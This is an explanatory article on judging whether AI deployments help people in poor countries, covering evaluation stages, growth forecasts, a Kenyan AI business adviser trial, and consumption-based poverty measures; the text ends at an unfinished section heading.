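# How to judge whether AI benefits people in poor countries: income, consumption, health, education and agency

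## What a claim that AI benefits poor countries says

Governments, development banks, charities and AI companies use different standards to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) benefits people in poor countries. Some look at national income, and others at household consumption, health, schooling, or how much control people have over their own lives. AI reaches these people through deployments, which are AI systems put to use for particular people in a particular place. Examples include a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana reach by text message, software that helps clinics in Bangladesh screen for eye disease, and a weather forecast for farmers in the Indian state of Telangana. Most claims of benefit leave out the standard, but a deployment that does well by one standard can show no benefit by another.

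The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) covers AI in low- and middle-income countries, which are home to 6.8 billion people. It says AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. When the World Bank (2026) announced the study in August, it said this depends on governments acting quickly to close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

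In the foreword, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, applies the phrase about a decade to extending medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to people who now lack them. The reasoning starts from a shortage of experts. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7, and primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in rich countries. Training enough experts takes generations, but software that does part of an expert's work, or lets a nurse do it, could arrive much sooner.

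On this reading, the claim is true if expert advice spreads ten times as fast as it otherwise would. That could happen without making people healthier, if the advice is poor or they cannot act on it. Elsewhere the World Bank writes about economic growth, but even its most optimistic scenario, in which developing countries grow 4.9 percent a year instead of 4.1, is far from a tenfold acceleration. It ends its overview by urging governments to expand people's capabilities, improve public services, strengthen businesses and raise living standards. Spreading advice, increasing growth and meeting each of these goals are different achievements, and each would need its own evidence.

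The evidence so far is thin. Gill writes that the benefits are "already happening on a significant scale", but according to the overview, definitive evidence of faster growth, more and better jobs or better services at scale is "hard to find". Both can be true, because Gill's examples are single deployments. For instance, the tutor in Ghana produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning for about $5 a pupil, but that result doesn't show whether schooling has improved across a country. In health, a review for the World Bank started from 9,762 studies of AI tools. It found 57 that tested a tool for frontline health workers on real patients in a poor setting. Of those, 17 gave causal evidence about health, quality of care or efficiency, so some of the 17 may not have measured effects on health. More than half of the government agencies the bank surveyed had no mechanism for evaluating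 how their AI performs.

### Objectives and indicators, ends and means

An objective is the outcome that ultimately has to improve, and by which people judge a claim of benefit. An indicator is a quantity people record as a sign of progress towards the objective. In Bangladesh, the indicator was the number of patients whom clinics screened each day for an eye complication of diabetes, and AI raised it by nearly 40 percent. The objective is presumably that fewer people with diabetes lose their sight, which also requires a correct reading of the scan, a referral, and a treatment the patient can reach and afford. If the district has no eye surgeon, screening can rise by 40 percent while just as many people go blind. Sight may well have improved in Bangladesh, but the screening figure is not enough to establish that.

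People also value some things for themselves (ends) and others for what they bring (means). Money is the usual example of a means. After receiving weather forecasts in Telangana, some farmers raised their farm spending by as much as a third, while others made net savings of as much as $560. The World Bank counts both responses as gains, which is sensible because a farmer who expects good rains should plant more and one who expects bad rains should hold back. So neither higher nor lower spending is good in itself. To know whether the farmers are better off, one has to look at the harvest and what it lets the family eat, buy and do.

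An indicator need not be a means. A child's height is a good indicator of whether she has had enough to eat, but being tall does not feed her. Clean water is a means to health whether or not anyone records it. Income can be an indicator or a means, and for a finance ministry that reports growth as its success, it is in practice the objective.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a school's pupils average 40 marks out of 100 in mathematics in January, start using a tutoring chatbot, and average 52 in December. Some of the 12-mark gain may have come from a year of ordinary lessons. Working out the chatbot's share requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same pupils without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this directly, because these pupils did use it.

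A randomized trial estimates it by drawing lots. Take 200 pupils, draw 100 names from a hat, and give the chatbot to those 100 only. Because chance alone decided who got it, the two groups should be alike on average in ability, family income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In December the chatbot group averages 52 and the other group 49. The estimated effect is

52 − 49 = 3 marks,

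a quarter of the apparent gain. Had the pupils chosen for themselves, the keener ones would probably have signed up, and the comparison would have credited the chatbot with their keenness.

Even when pupils are assigned to two groups by lot, the groups' average marks can differ by chance. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 15 and each group has 100 pupils, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(15²/100 + 15²/100), or about 2.1 marks. If the chatbot had no effect, the averages would still differ by 3 marks or more, in either direction, about one time in six. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the standard error falls to 0.7, and a 3-mark difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The need for large groups is a large part of why good trials are expensive.

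"Without the deployment" also needs a specific meaning. Suppose the school could have spent the same money on printed workbooks, and a third group of pupils, who used them, averaged 53. Pupils with the chatbot then score 3 marks more than those in ordinary lessons but 1 mark less than those with workbooks. Both results are correct, and a company selling the chatbot will prefer to report the first. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which the Washington think tank drew up with some thirty experts, lists a human teacher, a paper-based process and a simpler chatbot among the possible comparisons. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* asks evaluators to describe exactly what the comparison group received, because "business as usual" may mean a good teacher in one school and no teacher in another.

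The choice of comparison has changed the verdict on at least one real system. In Bangladesh, researchers trained a model to identify poor households from mobile phone records so that cash aid could go to them. Its error rate was about 20 percent higher than that of the conventional method, which the model's accuracy alone would not have shown. The conventional method, called a proxy means test, estimates how poor a household is from things such as its housing and possessions.

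### Four stages at which to evaluate a deployment

Much of what AI developers measure concerns their software rather than its effect on people's lives. *An AI Evaluation Framework for the Development Sector* sorts these measurements into four stages. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder that backs technology projects in poor countries, first developed the framework. It published the framework jointly with the Center for Global Development and J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes.

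1. The model: does the system give accurate and safe answers? Evaluators write a set of realistic questions with ideal answers (30 to 50 is the recommended minimum), score the system's replies against them, and then try to provoke it into harmful ones.
2. The product: do people start using it, and do they come back? The software can log this by itself, at little cost.
3. The user: does using it change what people know, feel or do? Here evaluators combine the logs with surveys and interviews.
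4. The impact: are people healthier, better taught or better off than they would have been without it? Only this stage requires a counterfactual.

The World Bank gives a hypothetical example of how a deployment can pass one stage and fail the next. A chatbot helps community health workers identify high-risk pregnancies. Suppose that it identifies them correctly, that the health workers use it every day, and that they advise more women to go to a clinic. The results at stages one to three look excellent. But as many mothers and babies die as before, because the women have no transport to the clinic where a doctor could treat them, and improving the model would not change that.

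A deployment can also fail between earlier stages. One eye-screening tool that was accurate in the laboratory rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took in their clinics, because the lighting there did not match the lighting in its training images.

FarmerChat is an AI adviser on crops and livestock that the non-profit Digital Green runs for about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports results for the first three stages. At the first stage, extra training raised the share of correct material that the system retrieved on one test of crop advice from 26 percent to above 50 percent. At the second, dropping a lengthy registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21 percent, and queries rose by 31 percent when a phone company waived the data charges.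 At the third, around seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey reported taking some practical action on their farm because of the advice. Randomized trials for the fourth stage are under way but have no results yet.

It is encouraging that seven in ten farmers said they acted on the advice, but this is self-reported, and a survey of users may well miss those who tried the service and gave up. Acting on advice also helps only if the advice is right, and with a recall of a little over 0.5, much of it may be incomplete. The Center for Global Development acknowledges that such a survey cannot replace a trial, and cites it as a reason to fund one.

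The early stages of evaluation are quick and cheap, and a trial of a chatbot that nobody opens would waste money, so the Center for Global Development advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too soon. But developers may stop at the second or third stage and report those results as benefits. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) states that data on engagement and technical performance cannot, on their own, show better learning, health, income or well-being. The Center for Global Development also warns that no single early measure predicts the final outcome reliably. One compromise is to combine several early measures into an index that forecasts that outcome, but the forecast is only as good as the evidence that the measures are correlated with the outcome.

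Some deployments do pass all four stages. In a randomized trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, pupils whose schools used Letrus, an AI system that comments on essays, wrote more, had more individual contact with their teachers and scored higher on a national writing test than pupils without it. The state then extended Letrus to all its schools. Someone still had to decide that writing scores were the right thing to raise. The Center for Global Development includes learning, illness, income and productivity in the fourth stage, but doesn't rank them or explain what to do when they conflict. The World Bank's version of the stages begins with a check that the AI model shares "your goals", which assumes that the reader already has goals.

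### The candidate objectives

Many calls for beneficial AI don't make that choice. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes a review of "beneficial AI use cases" and mentions socio-economic gains and development goals without choosing among them. People who do choose mostly pick one of the following.

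Income growth is a rise in income per person across a country, and it is the measure that finance ministries and development banks usually use. Household consumption is the value of what a household uses up in a period, including food it grows itself, and statistical offices in many poor countries use it to measure poverty. Capabilities are people's real freedoms to be and do things, such as being well nourished or able to read. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea, and the United Nations Development Programme based its human development reports on it. (The World Bank more often uses "capabilities" to mean what AI systems can do.) Health and education ministries, medical charities and most researchers who run trials directly measure outcomes such as child deaths and test scores. The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development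 Programme publishes with a research centre at Oxford, counts how many of ten deprivations in health, education and living standards a household suffers at once, and several governments use national versions of it.

Finally, agency is a person's ability to set and pursue goals they have reason to value. The Agency Fund takes its name from the idea. *How The Agency Fund is supporting programs focused on people* (Sow, 2025) describes the fund's founding premise that agency is the most powerful "accelerant of development outcomes". This premise treats agency as a means to development, whereas Sen also values it for itself. Governments make a related argument about whole countries when they fear depending on a few American and Chinese companies that they could not stop using without serious loss.

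## Income growth as the objective

### GDP per person, median income and productivity

The usual measure of national income is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. A loaf of bread counts towards GDP, but the flour used to make it does not count separately. Income growth is a rise in GDP per person, which is GDP divided by the population, after adjusting for inflation.

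Because GDP per person is an average, it can rise while most people earn no more than before. Median income is the income of the person in the middle of a ranking from poorest to richest. Suppose five people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $40,000 a year. Their average income is $10,000 and their median is $3,000. If AI doubles the income of the richest, the average rises to $18,000 and the median stays at $3,000. GDP also includes profits that foreign companies earn in the country and take home.

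Productivity is output per worker, or per hour of work. It contributes to GDP per person together with the share of people who work:

GDP ÷ population = (GDP ÷ workers) × (workers ÷ population)

If AI lets an accounting firm do the same work with half the staff, the firm's productivity doubles. The country's output rises only if the accountants who lose their jobs go on to produce something else. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), values the time that people save with AI at $2.7 trillion a year, roughly what the hours would have cost in wages. Those hours also add to growth only if people do something productive with them.

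### The argument for growth

Few people value GDP for itself. The argument for making it the objective is that growth brings most of the things people do value. It has three premises:

1. Health, schooling and material comfort rise with national income.
2. Growth causes much of that rise.
3. AI deployments differ enough in their effect on growth that people can choose between them on that basis.

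The development economist Lant Pritchett has defended the first two. *National Development Delivers* (2022) compares countries on the Social Progress Index, which combines more than fifty non-economic indicators such as nutrition, sanitation and access to schooling. Pritchett found no country that combined high national development with low well-being, or the reverse. Income mattered most in the poorest countries and for basic needs. However, Pritchett's definition of national development includes a capable and responsive government as well as a productive economy, so the finding supports something broader than GDP growth.

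Income and health could also rise together because healthy people earn more, or because good government improves both. In *Wealthier Is Healthier* (1996), Pritchett and Lawrence Summers tried to isolate the effect of income on health by studying income changes whose causes were unlikely to affect health directly, such as shifts in the world prices of a country's exports. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in income per person lowers infant mortality by 2 to 4 percent in the long run. This is plausible, since richer families buy more food and richer governments can pay for clinics and water pipes.

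John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt drew a practical conclusion in *Growth and the Case Against Randomista Development* (2020). "Randomistas" are economists who favour programmes that randomized trials can test, such as bed nets or cash grants. Nobody can assign a country's economic policy by lot, so, Halstead and Hillebrandt argued, charities that insist on trials overlook the reforms behind the growth of China and India. Suppose that $1 million buys either a tested programme worth $5 million to its recipients, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about a reform worth $100 billion. The chance is worth $100 million on average, twenty times as much as the programme, although it will probably come to nothing. (These numbers are invented, and the argument depends heavily on whether anyone can estimate the real ones.)

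Halstead and Hillebrandt recommended research and advocacy on economic policy. Applied to AI, their reasoning would favour software that moves cargo through a port faster over a chatbot that advises a few thousand mothers, even if only the chatbot has passed a trial.

### Testing the premises

Amartya Sen used exceptions to the link between income and health to argue against judging development by income. In the early 1980s Sri Lankans could expect to live to about 69 and Brazilians to about 64, though Brazil's income per person was around seven times as high. The Indian state of Kerala was no richer than the rest of the country, yet by about 1990 its people were living more than ten years longer than the Indian average. The governments of Sri Lanka and Kerala had spent for decades on schools, clinics and cheap food. Sen explained in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that they could afford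 this because health care and teaching consist mostly of labour, which costs little where wages are low.

A defender of growth can reply that these are exceptions, and that long lives in Sri Lanka and Kerala did not bring much material comfort. Many Keralites left to work in the Gulf. That seems right, so the premise is more reliable for comfort than for health. Even where growth improves health, it matters who receives the money. Sudhir Anand and Martin Ravallion (1993) found that across poor countries, higher average income went with longer lives because the poor earned more and governments spent more on health. Once they accounted for both, average income made no further difference.

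Medical knowledge can also spread without growth. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, which helped countries at every level of income. An AI system that brought good diagnosis to rural clinics would likewise improve health without income growth, and a ministry that looked only at GDP would miss most of its value.

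Choosing deployments by their effect on growth is even harder. Suppose an AI tool raises the profits of 10,000 Kenyan businesses by $20 a month each. That adds $2.4 million a year to an economy of roughly $120 billion, or 0.002 percent. Kenya's growth rate changes by far more than this from year to year, so nobody could detect the tool's effect in the national accounts. A deployment big enough to show up there would probably reach the whole country, leaving no part of Kenya without it for comparison. A trial can measure the profits of businesses that use the tool, but it will usually miss what happens to their competitors.

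Economists can still reason about which deployments are likely to matter. What AI does for a poor country depends on what is holding that country back, according to Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*. Software that predicts faults in the electricity grid could be very valuable where blackouts stop factories, and nearly useless where factories have power but no customers. The only numbers available for effects on whole economies, though, are forecasts.

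### Forecasts of growth and divergence

Most near-term forecasts are modest. *AI Meets Trade* uses a model of trade between countries to project that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade. It covers the members of the OECD and the G20, which leaves out almost all of the poorest countries. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain something in this model, because they can import cheaper goods from faster adopters. Even in the World Bank's most optimistic growth scenario, developing economies would be only about 8 percent larger after ten years than they would otherwise be.

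Rich countries will probably gain more from AI than poor ones. Using data on 56 economies and 16 industries, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues expect generative AI to widen income gaps between countries in the near term. Today's AI mainly helps with office work, and poor countries have little office work. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, also points to their small share of knowledge-intensive services. The economist Daniel Björkegren writes in an essay, *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, that fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries are managers, professionals or technicians, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. A firm without marketing staff, for example, gains nothing from AI that makes marketing staff more productive. Björkegren adds that AI able to do professional work with little supervision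 might help these firms more than AI that assists experts, since they have few experts. He and two co-authors returned to the subject in a working paper, *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026).

People in poor countries also use AI less. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which tracks use of the company's own AI models, found that use per person rises strongly with national income. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would predict. Closing this gap might not be enough. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that a technology can spread widely without poor countries' productivity catching up. They think the ability to use new knowledge productively matters more than access.

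The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could end some fifty years in which incomes in poorer countries were, on the whole, catching up. The UNDP argues that countries differ greatly in their electricity supplies, skills, computing power and governments, and that those already ahead will gain first. The World Bank shares this concern. Its promise of a century's progress in a decade was conditional, and it also expects AI to widen gaps between countries unless governments act. It is optimistic because countries can use small, cheap AI tools without building large models or data centres. If use of AI stays at current levels, however, it expects a much smaller effect on productivity in developing economies than in advanced ones.

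### A model of delayed adoption

These forecasts assume that AI remains a useful tool for workers. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models what would happen to poor countries if AI and robots came to do nearly all work. Rafael Latham-Proença, who built the model, makes grants at Coefficient Giving to speed up growth in poor countries.

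The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine performs. If *f* is the share of tasks that machines perform, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers, output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

A country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. So the more tasks machines can do, the faster the economy can grow. In the central scenario, the share of tasks machines can do, *f*, rises in the richest countries for 15 years until machines do every task, and growth there reaches about 18 percent a year.

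Poor countries follow the same path some years later. An employer replaces a worker when a machine becomes cheaper. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 and saves the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, it replaces a worker who costs $2,000 and loses the employer $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates on machines and often lack reliable electricity to run them. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note to the model, shows how a steady fall in the cost of machines then produces a fixed delay. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is

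3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 years.

Ten years is also the central estimate. As a rough check, smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and they are far cheaper than industrial robots.

A fixed delay produces a growing income gap when growth speeds up. If one country is ten years behind an otherwise identical country that grows by 2 percent a year, the leader is 22 percent richer (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If the leader grows by 18 percent a year, it is more than five times as rich (1.18¹⁰ ≈ 5.2). After 25 years in the central scenario, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world produces in a year.

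The model compares this outcome with one in which poor countries adopt AI immediately. Compared with a world without AI, poor countries in the model eventually become enormously richer. The forecast therefore supports both the claim that AI will benefit poor countries and the claim that it will leave them behind. It covers only average income across 5.4 billion people, so it cannot show whether the typical person gains.

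Latham-Proença's most doubtful assumption, which the author accepts is necessary for the result, is that robots will be able to do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Without them the acceleration would end early, and poor countries could specialise in goods that need human hands. Many economists expect far less growth in any case. The IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa adds only about 4 percent to GDP over ten years. Latham-Proença replies that people who expected rapid progress in AI have been more accurate over the past five years than the sceptics. This is true, but their record is mostly about software rather than robots.

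In other models, poor countries can lose outright. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), robots make investment in rich countries so profitable that capital leaves poor ones, whose GDP falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the fall may be permanent, because unskilled labour is poor countries' most abundant resource. If AI mainly replaces skilled workers, standard trade theory implies that unskilled workers' wages rise relative to those of skilled workers, though the profits still go to whoever owns the AI.

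In a sequel, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença advises poor countries to help their firms acquire AI-enhanced machines, and expects that labour-intensive exports will probably stop working as a route to growth. Anyone who accepted this model and ranked AI deployments by their effect on growth would place a factory robot well above an advice chatbot.

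### AI and jobs

Jobs are one of the main ways growth reaches households. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. Early data fit these estimates. According to the World Bank, ChatGPT has displaced far more workers in high-income countries, and employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors where AI can do the most.

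These percentages describe what AI could do in each job, and the losses may come before the gains. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) found that even in low-income countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have a good enough internet connection for AI to be used in their work. Workers whom AI could help are more likely to lack one. The usual estimates also assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks in every country. Skills surveys show that workers in developing countries do much less of the analytical work that generative AI is good at, so Gmyrek and colleagues think the risks and benefits there are both smaller than those estimates imply.

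About four in five jobs in poor countries fall into neither of the World Bank's groups, and many of these are on farms or in street trade. AI could therefore raise average income while barely changing the median. The IMF working paper on time savings found that in developing economies, nearly all the value of AI use went to a small group of professionals. On an index where 1 appears to mean complete concentration, these countries scored close to 1, while high-income countries averaged 0.4 to 0.5.

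### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a trial that directly tested whether AI raises the incomes of small business owners. The researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and to avoid costly or high-tech ones.

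Otis and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so these were not the poorest Kenyans. After three surveys of revenue and profit, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the adviser and the other 318 to receive links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. They chose the guides as a placebo because earlier studies had found that such texts almost never have any effect. Four more surveys followed over about two months, and 97 percent of the owners completed all four.

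Average monthly profit rose from 19,010 to 25,987 Kenyan shillings (37 percent) among owners with the adviser, and from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings (28 percent) among owners with the guides. Without the second group for comparison, the whole 37 percent rise would have looked like the adviser's effect. Profits vary so much between small businesses that a gap of this size between the groups can easily arise by chance. On the main measure, which combines weekly and monthly revenue and profit and adjusts for how each business was doing beforehand, Otis and colleagues found no detectable average effect. If the adviser had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they found would occur about one time in three.

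The average combined two opposite effects. Before the follow-up surveys, the researchers had registered a plan to compare owners who started above the median with those who started below it. The adviser made weaker businesses do nearly 10 percent worse and may have made stronger ones do over 15 percent better. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value is 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger, so the evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit.

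Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, with a median of 15 suggestions per owner in each, but they seem to have followed different suggestions. Among weaker owners with the guides, 41 percent reported discounts or advertising as changes to their business, and the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Price cuts are risky because they can sharply reduce the profit on each sale. If a trader buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10 percent discount cuts the profit from 20 shillings to 10, and the trader has to sell twice as many to earn the same total. Stronger owners more often found ideas that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers. This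 explanation comes from exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the split itself.

The researchers had warned owners that the advice might be wrong and urged them to think before acting on it, but this evidently did not protect the weaker owners. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and one that asked for a shop's accounts before suggesting a discount might do better. Further trials should help settle this. Anderson (2026) registered one with entrepreneurs in Kampala, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*. Innovations for Poverty Action is working on a pilot of a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. A World Bank trial, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, runs until July 2027.

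If the Kenyan pattern holds, whether such an adviser counts as a success depends on whether we measure average or median income. Suppose one strong business earns 40,000 shillings a month and two weak ones earn 10,000 each. The strong one gains 15 percent, or 6,000 shillings, and the weak ones lose 10 percent, or 1,000 each. Total income rises by 4,000 shillings, but the median falls from 10,000 to 9,000. Someone aiming to raise GDP per person would expand the service, while someone aiming to raise the median would withdraw it or limit it to stronger businesses. The rise in total income might also overstate growth, because a car wash that gains customers may be taking them from another car wash.

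## Household consumption as the objective

Average income can rise while the poorest families gain nothing, so economists who study poverty usually look at households. In most poor countries they measure what a household consumes rather than what it earns. If consumption is the objective, an AI deployment benefits people when they can eat, wear and use more than they would have without it.

### Why consumption rather than income

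Poor households' incomes often vary far more than their living standards. A farmer might sell a harvest worth $1,200 in November and earn nothing else all year, yet the family uses about $100 worth of goods every month by saving, storing grain and borrowing from relatives. Economists call this consumption smoothing. Judged by monthly income, the family would appear well off in November and destitute for the other eleven months, so one month's consumption is a better guide to how it lives than one month's income.

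Much of what poor families eat is food they grew themselves and never sold. If a family eats half its maize, that half is missing from its cash income, but an interviewer can value it at the local market price and count it as consumption. Many people also earn irregularly and keep no accounts. A woman who sells tomatoes, washes clothes and receives money from a son in the city may not know what she earned last month, but she can probably remember what her family ate last week.

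Consumption can be a misleading measure of how well off a household is. A family that sells its cow after a failed harvest can go on eating normally for a while, even though it is poorer. A farmer who spends spare cash on fertilizer may eat less this month and more next year. Careful surveys therefore also cover assets and debts.

To measure consumption, interviewers ask how much of each food on a long list the household bought, grew or received as a gift, often over the past week. For clothes and other occasional purchases, they ask about a longer period. Statisticians try to count a year's use of a bicycle instead of its full price. They divide the total by the number of people in the household. Small changes in method affect the result. Kathleen Beegle and colleagues (2012) tried eight survey designs on 4,000 Tanzanian households, and people who answered from memory reported less consumption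 than people who kept personal diaries. The gap was larger among poorer households.

### The $3-a-day line

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day in 2021 purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars. One PPP dollar is the amount of local money that buys as much as a dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Since many things cost less in poor countries, $3 PPP may be little more than $1 at the exchange rate. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026) converts the line into a budget of $675 a month, in 2026 prices, for a family of six, the typical size of an extremely poor household. That budget has to cover everything, including food and housing.

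In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world's population, lived below this line in 2024, down from 43 percent in 1990. It projects 9.8 percent for 2026. The bank's previous estimate for 2024, published in March, was 22.5 million people higher, mainly because it relied on an extrapolation that a new South Asian survey has since replaced.

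Some scholars want to drop the $3 line, or add another ten or fifteen times as high, because the $3 line is a poor measure of hardship in middle-income countries. The bank replies that a $30 line would shift attention towards countries such as Slovakia and Hungary. The choice of line affects which AI deployments count as reducing poverty. Many of the Kenyan business owners who tried the WhatsApp adviser probably lived on more than $3 a day, and nearly all on less than $30.

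People still below the extreme poverty line have gained little from growth. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026), average consumption worldwide rose by about 70 percent between 1990 and 2026, from $13 to $22 a day. Among the extremely poor, average consumption rose by about 10 percent, to $1.95 a day, but it has fallen over the past decade.

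Part of this contrast comes from the definition. Anyone whose consumption rises above $3 leaves the group, so the group's average can never reach $3, however many people escape poverty. Tracking the poorest tenth of the world's population is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the poverty line. The World Bank finds that this group's incomes grew by only 0.1 percent a year over the last decade, so the definition doesn't fully explain the stagnation. In sub-Saharan Africa, consumption growth among the poorest was close to zero between 2019 and 2025. An AI boom could likewise raise world income while barely raising these people's consumption.

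### Three measures of poverty

The share of people below the line says nothing about how far below it they are. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a formula that covers both:

P_α = (1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

Here *N* is the number of people in the population, *z* is the poverty line and *yᵢ* is the consumption of person *i*. The sum includes only people below the line. The exponent α sets how much the depth of poverty matters:

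- With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, and the result is the headcount, the share of people who are poor.
- With α = 1, each poor person counts in proportion to their shortfall, and the result is the poverty gap.
- With α = 2, the result is the squared poverty gap. Someone 50 percent below the line then counts 25 times as much as someone 10 percent below it.

Suppose half the people in a village live on $2.50 a day and half on $6. An AI business adviser arrives. It gives the poorer half bad advice, and their consumption falls by 5 percent to $2.375. The richer half do well out of it, and theirs rises by 15 percent to $6.90. (The numbers are invented, but the Kenyan trial found a similar split between weaker and stronger businesses.)

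At first each poor villager is $0.50, or one-sixth, short of the $3 line. Half the villagers are poor, so the poverty gap is ½ × ⅙ = 0.083. Afterwards the shortfall is $0.625 and the poverty gap is 0.104.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consumption per day | $4.25 | $4.64 | +9% |
| Headcount | 50% | 50% | none |
| Poverty gap | 0.083 | 0.104 | +25% |
| Squared poverty gap | 0.014 | 0.022 | +56% |

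A company could truthfully announce that its adviser raised living standards by 9 percent without pushing anyone into poverty, even though the poor were eating less than before. A government that cares only about the poverty headcount also has a reason to neglect the poorest, because moving someone from $2.95 to $3.05 reduces the headcount and moving someone from $1 to $2 does not.

### What an extra dollar is worth

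Poverty measures ignore changes in consumption above the poverty line. Another approach counts everyone's gains but gives more weight to those of poorer people. An extra dollar a day might let someone living on $2.50 a day eat a second meal, while someone living on $60 would hardly notice it. Economists often set the value of consumption *c* equal to its natural logarithm, ln(*c*). The value of a small extra amount is then proportional to 1/*c*, so an extra cent is worth 6/2.5 = 2.4 times as much to a villager living on $2.50 as to one living on $6. With this measure, equal percentage gains have equal value, so doubling anyone's consumption does the same amount of good.

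Some evidence supports this curve. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that life satisfaction rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income, within and between countries. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, uses logarithmic values to compare programmes.

In the invented village, each poorer person loses ln(2.5/2.375) = 0.051 and each richer person gains ln(6.9/6) = 0.140. On this scale the adviser does more good than harm, even though the poverty gap grew by a quarter. If value is instead −1/*c*, an extra cent is worth nearly six times as much to the poorer villager as to the richer one, and the gains and losses almost cancel out. The verdict therefore depends on how much priority the poor should have, which is partly a moral question. An evaluator who reports only the average also takes a position on that question, because the average gives the poor no priority.

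### Cash as the benchmark

Even an AI deployment that raises poor people's consumption may be a poor use of money, if giving them the cash would have raised it more. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) ran a randomized trial of large one-off grants from the charity GiveDirectly to poor households in rural Kenya. Nine months after the grants began, monthly household consumption was $193 in PPP terms, compared with $158 without them. In a later Kenyan trial, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) found that neighbours who received no grant also gained, because recipients spent money at local businesses.

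Suppose an AI service costs $50 per household and raises each household's consumption by $30. A trial would show that the service raises consumption, but the families would have been better off receiving the $50 in cash. Cash also lets people decide what they need most.

Many AI services, however, cost far less than this. The World Bank reports that advice to farmers by automated phone call can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer a year. Leaving aside development costs, such a service beats cash if it raises a farmer's consumption by more than about 15 cents a year. No affordable trial could detect an effect that small. For very cheap deployments, the cash test therefore depends mostly on whether the average effect is positive, and bad advice can make it negative.

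Cash is also a poor substitute for goods that people can share. A farmer who is given fifteen cents cannot buy a monsoon forecast with it. Making a good forecast takes expensive research, but sending it to one more farmer costs almost nothing, so private companies have little reason to produce one.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

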